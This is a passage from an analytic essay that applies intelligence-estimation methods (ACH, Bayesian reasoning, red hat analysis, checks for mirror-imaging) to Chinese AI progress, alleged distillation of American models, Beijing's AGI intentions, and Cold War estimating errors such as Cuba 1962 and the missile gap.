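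The agencies drew that conclusion from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of requests reflects a company's effort rather than how much its model improved. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens from distillation would be less than a thousandth of the total. Distillation could still be important, because a small set of well-chosen examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal in the last stage of training.

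The advisory's account of R1 also has a problem with dates. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released during 2025. Even so, most of the list can't explain the surprise of January 2025. The list also omits o1, the obvious teacher for a reasoning model. DeepSeek could have distilled GPT-4 or GPT-4o before R1's release, but the advisory gives no figures for that period.

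The agencies called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they offered no independent accounting. Even if the popular version of the figure was wrong, a reader still would not know how much distillation saved.

The US agencies wrote that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that this is a claim about awareness, not direction. An official who repeats it as "China's government is stealing our models" changes the judgment by dropping "likely" and accusing the government of the theft itself.

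### What the companies and insiders say

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published its own account. The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts of the exchanges with Claude that it attributes to each company. The earlier counts come from SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), an American think tank study, and the September counts come from 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), a report published on a Chinese financial news site.

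| Company | Disclosed in February or June 2026 | Disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | — |
| MiniMax | 13 million | — |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |

The counts are more specific than anything Kratsios offered, and those for Moonshot cover the weeks just before K3's release. But only Anthropic has the logs, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified the counts. None of the dated counts covers the months before R1. SCSP adds that analysts can't use a narrowing benchmark gap to separate Chinese engineering gains from the effects of distillation.

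Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing some customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, through 5,380 accounts it considered fraudulent, according to the Taiwanese report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). If that is true, a tester who reaches Kimi through Moonshot's own service could unknowingly measure Claude and overestimate the rival's capabilities. Testers can rule this out by running the published weights themselves, but Moonshot did not release K3's weights until 26 July, ten days after the announcement.

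Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's report, and DeepSeek did not answer a question sent outside office hours. China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' accusations baseless. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). Reuters reported that in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm promises. Distillation is standard, and Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat research, said that Anthropic uses it too but objects to competitors doing it without permission.

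Most of these statements have little diagnostic value. The Chinese government would deny the accusation whether or not it was true. American officials also have reasons to favour distillation as an explanation, since it suggests that their export controls still work and that China's progress depended on American models.

The most useful disagreement is among people closer to the work, who accept that distillation happens but differ on how much it contributes. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second account fits the public evidence better, because K3's design and R1's reproducible method clearly contributed something. But "one factor" is consistent with distillation accounting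 for anywhere from a tenth of the improvement to most of it.

### Evidence of hidden chips

This explanation has the least public evidence. A few days after R1's release, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's restricted H100 chips but could not mention them because of the export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek's work relied on chips that complied with the controls. By Wang's account, DeepSeek could not confirm his claim even if it were true, so its silence is not evidence for or against it.

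In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. This is plausible, since American prosecutors have brought several cases over smuggled chips. But the hypothesis that Moonshot has some restricted chips is very different from the hypothesis that it has enough to explain K3, since a few hundred would not be enough. An analyst can easily treat evidence for the first as evidence for the second.

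### An invented case

This case and its numbers are invented. A laboratory in a rival country releases a model far better than anyone expected. An analyst lists three hypotheses: efficient training on the chips the laboratory declared (E), distillation of American models (D), and a large hidden cluster of undeclared chips (H). The analyst estimates how likely each of four items of evidence would be under each hypothesis.

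For example, the analyst assumes that a model trained on another model's answers does badly on unfamiliar questions, so weak scores on held-out tests are likely under D. Finding no suspicious traffic in American companies' logs is unlikely under D, because millions of requests usually leave traces. The analyst is unsure what a hidden cluster would imply about any of the items, and so assigns every item 0.5 under H.

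In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the analyst favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. To use this method, the analyst converts each likelihood to a score of +1 if it is 0.6 or higher, −1 if it is below 0.4, and 0 otherwise.

| Evidence | E | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technical report fits the declared chips | 0.8 (+1) | 0.6 (+1) | 0.5 (0) |
| Scores on held-out tests are weak | 0.3 (−1) | 0.8 (+1) | 0.5 (0) |
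| American logs show no suspicious traffic | 0.8 (+1) | 0.3 (−1) | 0.5 (0) |
| Staff members' accounts match the report | 0.8 (+1) | 0.6 (+1) | 0.5 (0) |
| ACH total, counting only minuses | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Likelihoods multiplied together | 0.154 | 0.086 | 0.063 |

ACH ranks the hidden cluster first, although not one item of evidence points to it. Bayes' rule, which multiplies the likelihoods by the base rates, ranks it last under every assumption in the next table. (Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

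| What the analyst assumes | E | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates | 51% | 29% | 21% |
| Base rates of 45%, 45% and 10% | 60% | 34% | 5% |
| The same base rates, without the staff accounts | 53% | 40% | 8% |
| The same base rates, without the staff accounts or the report | 45% | 45% | 10% |

If the staff were only repeating the published report, their accounts add no evidence and the third row is right. In that case, counting them as separate evidence made efficient training look better supported than it was. The correction would not change the ACH result, because no hypothesis had received a minus for the staff accounts.

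H wins the tally because it makes no definite prediction. A hidden cluster is compatible with a tidy or messy report, strong or weak scores, and quiet or busy logs. As with the hypothesis that India was hiding its preparations for a nuclear test, no evidence would count against it. Analysts who also counted the pluses, as most of the trained analysts in the British trial did, would give E and D +2 each and H 0, and would put the hidden cluster last.

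Bayes' rule can be misused here too. A suspicious analyst could argue that a laboratory hiding a cluster would make sure that its report and its staff gave the same account, and raise those two likelihoods under H from 0.5 to 0.9. H would then lead with 46% if the base rates were equal, but would reach only 16% if its own base rate were 10%. The base rate therefore matters most for the hypothesis about which the evidence is least informative, and the analyst needs to justify it with something other than suspicion, such as how often investigators have found large undeclared clusters behind past releases. Setting it too low would cause the opposite error. With the original likelihoods, H becomes the most likely explanation if its base rate is above about 55% and E and D share the rest equally.

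### What a defender of the method would answer

A defender of ACH could fairly object that the analyst stopped at the tally, while Heuer's procedure also tests how far the ranking depends on a few items and whether the rival could have planted any of them. The sensitivity check would show that E and D each lose to H by a single mark, which comes from a likelihood of 0.3. If the analyst judged either likelihood to be 0.4, that hypothesis would tie with H. Any reviewer would also see the column of zeros, and a careful analyst would report that the evidence had not tested the hidden cluster, instead of calling it the most likely explanation.

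The deception check helps less. The laboratory controls both its report and what its staff say in public, so the analyst might discard both. The two remaining items leave the probabilities almost exactly at the base rates, as the last row of the table shows, so the analyst has learned very little from the evidence. The ACH totals, however, stay at −1, −1 and 0. An analyst who discards evidence because the rival might be deceiving them, and then reads the tally, will become more convinced that the rival is hiding something.

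The defence also assumes that analysts do the later steps, but many of the ACH users in the British trial skipped the sensitivity check.

A better remedy is to make the hypothesis specific enough that evidence can count against it. "The laboratory has at least 20,000 restricted chips at a site abroad" implies purchases, electricity use, leases and staff who travel there. Suppose collectors run a search for these signs that would detect such a cluster 70% of the time, and they find nothing. Finding nothing has a likelihood of 0.3 under H and nearly 1 under the other hypotheses. With a base rate of 10% and all four original items of evidence, this lowers the probability of H from 5% to under 2%. ACH would now give H a minus too, but only enough to produce a three-way tie. If the search did find these signs, the estimate would rise sharply, so the same step also helps an agency avoid missing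 a real cluster.

### When the causes mix

The invented case, like ACH and the simple form of Bayes' rule, treats the hypotheses as mutually exclusive. But a company can design an efficient architecture, train it partly on restricted chips and finish it with examples copied from Claude. The evidence about K3 fits some such mixture better than any single cause. Forcing analysts to choose one cause can produce a pointless argument in which one office cites K3's design, another cites Anthropic's logs, and both are right.

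An analyst could instead list the combinations of causes. Three possible causes make seven combinations, leaving out the one with no cause at all. Seven is about the most hypotheses Heuer thought workable, and many of the combinations would predict nearly the same evidence. It is simpler to estimate separately the probability that each cause was present. These probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, because more than one cause can be present.

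Officials also need to know how much each cause contributed. For K3, an analyst could estimate how many months later Moonshot would have reached the same level without using any outputs from American models, and give a range. Stopping distillation will hardly change the lag if the estimated delay is one month, but account checks may matter as much as chip controls if it is eight. According to Reuters, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. This suggests that the causes work together and that their contributions may not add up.

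Experiments could narrow the range. A government laboratory could train two copies of a small model, identical except that one also learns from a stronger model's answers, and measure the difference on held-out tests. The result might not carry over to a model of K3's size, but it would be better evidence of the benefit than the number of requests. American companies could also record when they block a large group of accounts, and analysts could forecast how much the blocked company's next model will improve. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, progress should slow after an effective block. The block would have to hold, which may be difficult. SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

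## Judging a rival's intentions without mirror-imaging

An agency can work out how Moonshot built Kimi K3 without learning what China's leaders want AI for. Analysts rarely have direct evidence of a leader's aims, so they ask what a sensible leader would do, and they tend to imagine one who thinks as they do. This is called mirror-imaging. The best-documented case is an American estimate of Soviet plans in Cuba.

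### Cuba, September 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union shipped large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), which gave the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies on 19 September, concluded that Moscow was strengthening Cuba's defences to deter an American invasion. The agencies granted that installing medium-range nuclear missiles there would bring Moscow a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base more likely and called either step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". They reasoned that Moscow would see that an offensive base might provoke the attack it wanted to prevent. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba.

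Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA office that drafted the estimate, explained in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that his analysts had no report of missiles on the way. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed more than a thousand reports from Cuba and found eight that might have pointed to offensive weapons, none of which had arrived in time. Without such reports, the analysts reasoned from the Soviet leaders' situation. Those leaders had been careful in earlier crises, and the analysts concluded that they must know how angry Americans were about a communist government in Cuba and would therefore not take the risk.

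The analysts had good evidence of Soviet caution and American anger, but they were guessing about what Soviet leaders knew and expected. In *The Perils of Analysis*, Smith (2007) found no sign in Kent's article that anyone had tested the guess. Smith wrote that the analysts' imagined Soviet leader was essentially a Western rational actor who spoke Russian and understood American public opinion.

According to Smith, who draws on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, Nikita Khrushchev feared an American invasion of Cuba and calculated that Washington would not dare to attack once the missiles were ready to fire. The analysts had therefore identified his main motive correctly, but wrongly assumed that he would choose the same means they would have chosen. Kent admitted that they had not considered missiles as a stronger deterrent. Even in hindsight, he guessed that Moscow had come to see America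 as weak, because that would have made the gamble look sensible to an American. According to Gaddis, however, Khrushchev saw America as aggressive.

Kent's defence was that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He added, correctly, that the crisis had confirmed his analysts' reading of the American mood, but their job was to predict what Khrushchev would do, including his mistakes. His stronger argument was that the same reasoning had been right in hundreds of other estimates. An analyst who predicted a reckless gamble every time would be wrong far more often. John McCone, the CIA's director, told senior officials on 10 August that he expected the missiles, but one correct hunch is little evidence that his method was better.

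The analysts could have given a better warning with the same reasoning by putting a probability on their guess. Suppose they were 90% sure that Moscow expected missiles to bring an American attack, and gave the missiles a 2% chance if Moscow expected this and a 50% chance if it didn't. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 7%, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that the guess was wrong. If they were only 70% sure, the overall chance rises to 16%. These figures are illustrative, but a one-in-six chance of nuclear missiles would have been a strong reason to send spy planes over western Cuba, where none flew for about five weeks before 14 October.

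### Red hat analysis

Red hat analysis is the structured technique that most directly addresses mirror-imaging. The CIA's *Tradecraft Primer*, which calls it red team analysis, describes roughly four steps.

1. The agency gathers people who know the foreign leader's country, position, personality and style of thinking. Fluency in the language is not enough.
2. The group members put themselves in the leader's circumstances and react to events as the leader would.
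3. They write questions in the first person, such as "How would I see this news?", "What worries me personally?" and "Whose advice would I ask for?"
4. They draft the papers that might cross the leader's desk, with recommendations or orders. The agency presents the result as a way to provoke thought and not as its own forecast.

In 1962 it would have been useful for analysts to ask, from Khrushchev's position, "How do I know what the Americans will tolerate?" Kent asked similar questions after the crisis. He wondered whether the Soviet ambassador in Washington had reported the American mood, whether Khrushchev read embassy reports at all, and whether Moscow trusted stolen documents more than anything an ambassador could learn from newspapers. An analyst who asked these questions in August would have had reason to doubt that the Kremlin understood American anger.

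Yet Kent had no patience with red teams. He described one intelligence service that had set up a mock Kremlin staff that included former Communists. The staff soon produced flawless Marxist solutions that no real Soviet leader "would have given the time of day". He objected that people who understand an ideology do not necessarily understand the few individuals in charge. The objection applies equally to an American analyst who writes as Xi Jinping by stringing together Party phrases.

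### Does taking the other side's view help?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of red hat analysis itself. Psychologists have tested the skills it depends on, though, and found that people gain little from imagining an opponent's view but may gain a lot from acting out the conflict.

In *Role Thinking* (2011), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong compared thinking about each side's view of a conflict with acting out the parts. They described nine real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover bid. They told participants to think about how each side saw the situation, then choose from a short list the decision the parties had actually made. Students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts, 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of students instead took the parts and negotiated with one another,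 they reached the real decision 60% of the time.

The likely reason is that one person can't work out in their head how several parties will react to one another. A group playing the parts finds out. The evidence has limits, since it comes from nine conflicts and from researchers who had promoted the method for years. The participants also had the possible decisions in front of them, which analysts usually don't. (In 1962 the analysts did have the right answer on their list.)

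*Perspective Mistaking* (2018), by Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, reports 25 experiments in which people judged things such as a stranger's emotions or a partner's preferences. Telling people to take the other person's perspective did not consistently improve their accuracy and, overall, slightly reduced it, though it sometimes made them more confident. Asking the other person did help. An analyst can't interview Xi, but can read what he tells Party audiences and talk to people who have briefed him, which is closer to asking than to imagining his perspective.

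Other experiments have had mixed results. Adam Galinsky and colleagues found in 2008 that negotiators who considered what the other side was thinking were better at finding deals that suited both sides. But those negotiators were talking to their opponents and could correct a wrong guess. In competitive games, Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman found in 2006 that people who considered the others' point of view expected them to be selfish and then took more for themselves. A red hat team could make the same mistake and overstate the threat from a rival.

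An agency that wants better predictions should therefore role-play the conflict several times, with people playing every side, and count the outcomes. For the Cuban missile crisis, that would have meant people playing Khrushchev, Castro, the Soviet defence minister and the American president, each given only the information the real person had.

### The case that Beijing is racing

American officials and researchers disagree about whether China's leaders are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or mainly want to spread existing AI through the economy.

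The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the fullest argument that China is racing to build AGI. The foundation is an American research organisation that works closely with Chinese documents. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to enter AI's uncharted frontiers, and in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, he told the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI. Officials below him have funded institutions with general AI in their names. The city of Beijing helped found an institute in 2020 to build agents with human cognitive abilities, and in 2023 it issued measures that included exploring new paths to general AI. Shanghai started its own programme in 2025. On the paper's view, frontier research and wide adoption are parts of one strategy, so evidence of adoption is not evidence against a race.

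Some company founders say openly that they are pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said that his laboratory is betting on three paths to AGI. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* adds evidence that such ideas reach the top leadership. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who believes that AGI must cope with its physical and social surroundings and not just process data, briefed the Politburo at a session Xi chaired.

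American officials have generally tended to see a race with China but have said little about what China is racing for. The 2025 threat assessment, for example, gave China's goal as overtaking America in AI influence by 2030. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The 2030 date matches China's 2017 plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by then, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). China could reach that goal through robots and cheap models without trying to build AGI.

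### The case that Beijing wants adoption

In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), known in English as the AI Plus directive. It calls for use of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described this as a goal of integrating AI across 90% of the economy, which is much broader than the Chinese text. According to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, pointed out at Davos that the directive never mentions AGI. He said the omission reflected the government's emphasis on adoption, not ignorance of AGI's importance.

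Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal is a general-purpose technology that will speed up many industries, not AGI. Chinese spending is consistent with that goal. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. One of the main targets of the state's new $138 billion venture capital fund is AI that works in the physical world, such as robots. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) similarly contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

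But the gap in spending is weaker evidence of intent than it looks. Chinese companies can't freely buy the best chips and have less capital, so they would spend less even if Beijing wanted to race. Analysts learn more from what Beijing does when it has a choice. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia makes for the Chinese market. That order fits better with leaders who would accept a delay to become independent of American suppliers than with leaders racing to AGI, who would want every chip they could get.

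### Half a sentence in a five-year plan

Both camps cite the same line in China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reported the official English, which says China will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document.

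The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI. The writer Johanna Costigan translates it that way in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of experts' comments on the plan. Qian answers that the planners list the term separately from general-purpose large models, so in the plan it probably means AGI. Qian accepts that the same words could safely be read as general-purpose AI in 2017, but the Jamestown Foundation counts their use that year as an early sign of AGI ambitions. The supposed race therefore starts in either 2017 or 2026, depending on the translation.

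Local use of the term 通用人工智能 (AGI) is loose. In December 2023 the region of Inner Mongolia held a competition for innovative *applications* of 通用人工智能, with more than 120 companies taking part. Nobody could have applied AGI in 2023, so the organisers must have meant existing general-purpose models. This weakens the Jamestown Foundation's list of local programmes, but not its evidence about the Beijing institute, whose stated aim is human cognitive ability.

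Whatever China's planners mean by AGI, their five-year plan only proposes to "explore" it. Costigan notes that the annual government work report, which sets the current year's priorities, did not mention AGI. A web forum writer observed in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* that the planners gave AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and concluded that they probably didn't understand what it was. This is mirror-imaging, because the writer assumes that anyone who understood AGI would consider it as important as the writer does. The planners may understand AGI well and doubt that it is close.

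### Observations that separate the two readings

The table lists observations an analyst might look for, and its middle columns give rough judgments of how likely each one would be under each reading.

| Observation | If leaders are racing for AGI | If they mainly want adoption | Seen by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state pools several companies' chips for one training run | Likely | Very unlikely | No public sign |
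| National planners give AGI a deadline or a budget | Likely | Unlikely | No |
| Officials let laboratories buy all the foreign chips they can | Likely | Uncertain | Not in 2025 |
| Beijing stops companies from publishing their best models | Likely | Less likely, as free models spread quickly | Reportedly under discussion |
| The state pays heavily for a domestic chip industry | Very likely | Very likely | Yes |
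| The state and companies invest in robots | Likely | Very likely | Yes |
| Founders say that they are building AGI | Very likely | Likely, as it attracts staff and investors | Yes |
| Planners mention AI far more often than before | Very likely | Very likely | Yes, 52 times against 6 in the previous plan |

Most of the evidence people cite is in the bottom half of the table. If the chip programme would be 95% likely in a rival that is racing and 90% likely in one pursuing adoption, observing it multiplies the odds of a race by only 1.06. Ten independent, equally weak observations would multiply them by about 1.7. Observing a pooled national training run, with likelihoods of 60% and 5%, would multiply them by 12.

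Chinese laboratories told visitors to a Shanghai conference in July that they felt no official pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). But press reports said Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Such restrictions would be only moderate evidence for the race reading, because a government worried about hackers might impose them too.

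The public evidence fits a mixed reading better than either simple one. In this reading, the leaders mainly want AI adoption and independence from American chips, but also fund some AGI research in case it matters. Qian calls this "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The public evidence can't exclude a secret national project, since it would look much the same if one were well hidden. To find such a project, an agency would have to look for its chips, electricity use and missing researchers, as with the hidden cluster in the previous section.

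### A red hat exercise on Beijing

A red hat team could use what Chinese leaders have said and heard to answer the first-person questions.

VandeHei's list of worries for China's leaders includes a population that has shrunk for four years running, youth unemployment of 19% and dependence on foreign chips. Chen Yixin, the head of China's spy agency, publicly warned in September that others could use AI for "cognitive warfare" against the country's political system.

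**What do I think happens to countries that fall behind?** At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi warned of a new historical injustice in AI. Analysts link the phrase to an old story within China about what the country suffered by missing earlier technological revolutions, according to CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026).

**What would AGI look like to me?** Many of the scientists and founders Qian quotes expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, and to take longer than the months or few years American executives predict.

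A paper drafted from these answers would probably recommend robots, factories, chips and political control of AI, with AGI as a long-term research subject. That matches the plan, but it proves little because the team already knew the plan. The exercise is more useful for finding what could change the leader's mind. A leader with those fears might quickly give up a patient strategy if an American laboratory seemed to be widening its lead by automating its own research. Analysts who conclude that Beijing is not racing should therefore give that judgment a short expiry date and name this trigger.

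### The opposite error

Analysts who distrust mirror-imaging can overcorrect and assume that a foreign government must want something different from what Americans want. They may then dismiss a real race. Qian describes many Western observers as relieved that China saw AI as an economic engine, and argues that this relief is getting harder to justify.

Qian draws evidence from what laboratories do. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in September 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days and fed records of its own work back into training. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code. American laboratories would call this the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Neither Chinese group used that term, so an analyst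 searching Chinese documents for American vocabulary would have missed both reports.

JPMorganChase describes a related mistake, the belief in some American circles that China could imitate but not innovate, which falsely reassured officials until DeepSeek released R1. Analysts can also exaggerate the differences between the two governments. In the DigiChina collection, the economist Martin Chorzempa finds the Chinese plan strikingly similar to America's AI Action Plan. Both treat AI as a strategic contest, aim to speed up its development and spread, and favour open models.

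Analysts can guard against either error by assessing the leaders' aims separately from the laboratories' abilities. Chinese companies automate their coding because it saves money and improves their models, whatever the Politburo thinks of AGI. An agency could therefore be right that Beijing isn't racing and still be surprised by what a Chinese company builds.

### When an estimate changes the rival

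Whether there were missiles in Cuba did not depend on what analysts wrote. China's aims are harder to estimate because American policy based on such estimates has already changed China's behaviour. The Wire China reports that the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips partly to keep an AGI lead over China. According to JPMorganChase, the underlying assumption was that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China got there first.

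China had wanted a leading chip industry since at least 2014, but Chan told Congress that American restrictions, starting with those on Huawei, greatly sped up the effort. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41%. According to Trivium China, the Party School's newspaper cited America's CHIPS Act as a precedent when it explained the "extraordinary measures" that planners wanted for key technologies.

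American chip restrictions prompted China's crash programme in chips, which an American analyst can cite as evidence that China is racing. The restrictions also made Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficiency, cheap models and robots, which need fewer chips, and another analyst can cite that as evidence that China is focused on adoption. Both would be treating a reaction to American policy as a sign of what China wanted all along.

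If Washington accepts the adoption reading and concludes that Beijing wants AI only for factories and hospitals, it has less reason to restrict chips. But chips bought to run hospital software can also train a frontier model, so relaxed controls could give China the means, and perhaps the desire, to race. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, also warns that looser American controls could help China progress towards designing and making its own chips.

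ACH and the key assumptions check have no step for separating a rival's original aims from its reactions to American decisions. An analyst could add one by asking whether each observed action began before or after a relevant American decision, and whether that decision could have caused it. The chip programme would then be weak evidence of original aims, while the 2018 speech, which came before the main controls, would count as much as it did before.

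Conditional forecasts, described earlier for the question of catching up, can also show how a rival's behavior may depend on one's own. Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts see a 20% chance that Beijing will start a national AGI project by the end of 2028 if Washington tightens controls, and an 8% chance if it doesn't. If tightening has a 30% chance, the overall probability is about 12%. If that estimate alarms officials and raises the chance of tightening to 70%, the overall probability rises to about 16%, though nothing has changed in Beijing. Publishing only the 12% would therefore help make it wrong, while publishing the two conditional figures would show officials the effect of their own choice.

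Role-playing with people on both sides is the only technique here that lets each side react to the other, and Green and Armstrong's 60% is a reason to try it. But the conflicts they tested were mostly single disputes that ended in one decision. Nobody has shown that the method works for a rivalry that lasts for years and depends on how fast a technology improves. Officials can also look for policies that make sense under either reading of the rival's intentions, such as protecting model weights from theft, so that they depend less on knowing which reading is right.

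Sometimes a government can act directly on the doubtful assumption. Smith suggests that an assumptions check in 1962 might have led Washington to tell Moscow plainly how it felt about Castro's Cuba. President Kennedy did warn publicly against offensive missiles there on 4 and 13 September, but the first missiles had already arrived by the second warning.

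## Threat inflation and underestimation

In September 1962 American analysts did not expect the Soviet missiles that were already arriving in Cuba. A year earlier they had corrected an overestimate of missiles inside the Soviet Union, cutting the estimated number of launchers from at least 140 to no more than 25. Because these estimates contain numbers and dates, readers can check them against declassified documents and later research, whereas nobody can score most judgments about a rival's aims.

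| Subject | What analysts expected | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers, mid-1961 | 140–200 | Probably four |
| Soviet Backfire bombers, early 1984 | Perhaps 500 built | About 235 in service |
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Most probably mid-1953 | Test on 29 August 1949 |
| Soviet biological weapons, mid-1980s | An offensive programme of uncertain size | Five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and plants |

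An overestimate is not always threat inflation, because analysts can read good evidence carefully and still guess too high.

### The missile gap

In the summer of 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review that Howard Stoertz wrote in 1968, traces how the estimate fell. By February 1960 the agencies expected 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the number at 10 to 25, which they later lowered. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the Soviet Union deployed only four of its first-generation ICBMs at its northern base, Plesetsk.

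Much of the error came from missing evidence. American sensors could track test firings but could not observe factories or most of Soviet territory. Kent, whose office also drafted these estimates, wrote in a February 1961 briefing note that his analysts were fairly sure of the missile's range and warhead. Their evidence on production and deployment was so poor that they "would prefer to pass over it completely". They gave numbers anyway, because the missile was the gravest threat to the United States and military planners needed a figure.

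Where evidence was missing, the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union could build ICBMs quickly and had strong strategic reasons to do so. They decided that finding no deployed missiles did not mean there were none. The agencies later concluded that Soviet leaders had chosen in 1958 to field only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. British analysts worked from nearly the same raw intelligence with different assumptions, and their ICBM estimates were more accurate, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles. In April 1960, a small American working group re-examined the evidence and reported that the only operational ICBM site was the test range itself. The official estimate changed little for another year, until analysts identified the first deployment complexes.

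The estimate was also too precise. The 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department, records that every member of the intelligence board thought a force of more than 200 unlikely. The Air Force's intelligence chief expected a number near the top of the range of 140 to 200. That range, based on evidence that Kent would rather have left out, fits the definition of threat inflation even if nobody intended to mislead.

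Group pressure seems to have mattered less. The agencies shared their evidence and invited dissent, and the Army often gave lower numbers. The CIA also consulted 40 outside advisers in 1958 and 1959, but they had no better evidence of deployment than the analysts did.

The agencies did not publish their estimates or compare them with American plans, but critics and defenders of President Eisenhower did both, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Kent's frank note remained an unpublished draft.

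A key assumptions check could have led analysts to question the premise that Moscow was building a large force. They would have had to say what they expected to see if it were, and what they would conclude if they kept looking and saw nothing. The check could not have supplied satellite photographs or kept the numbers out of an election campaign.

### Team B

In 1976 a contrarian technique itself produced threat inflation. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed that the agencies were underestimating Soviet strategic weapons. William Colby, the CIA's director, put off the board's request for a competing study in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed the next year. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes three rival panels.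 Two worked on technical questions, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, worked on Soviet objectives. The advisory board helped choose the members.

Pipes's panel wrote in its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that its task was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates allowed. Its members were chosen because they already took "a more somber view", and they had twelve weeks to do the work.

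The panel mainly accused the agencies of mirror-imaging. It argued that American experts regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. This was a fair question to raise, but the panel made the same mistake when it assessed the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. It conceded that the short training flights, the bases and the lack of a large tanker fleet all pointed to targets in Europe and China. But it argued that Moscow might still use the plane against America, partly because the United States planned to send its own medium-range FB-111 to Soviet targets with refuelling on the way. The Soviet force then had just over 20 Backfires, and the panel expected perhaps 500 by early 1984. Fareed Zakaria, writing in *Newsweek* in 2003, put the number in 1984 at 235.

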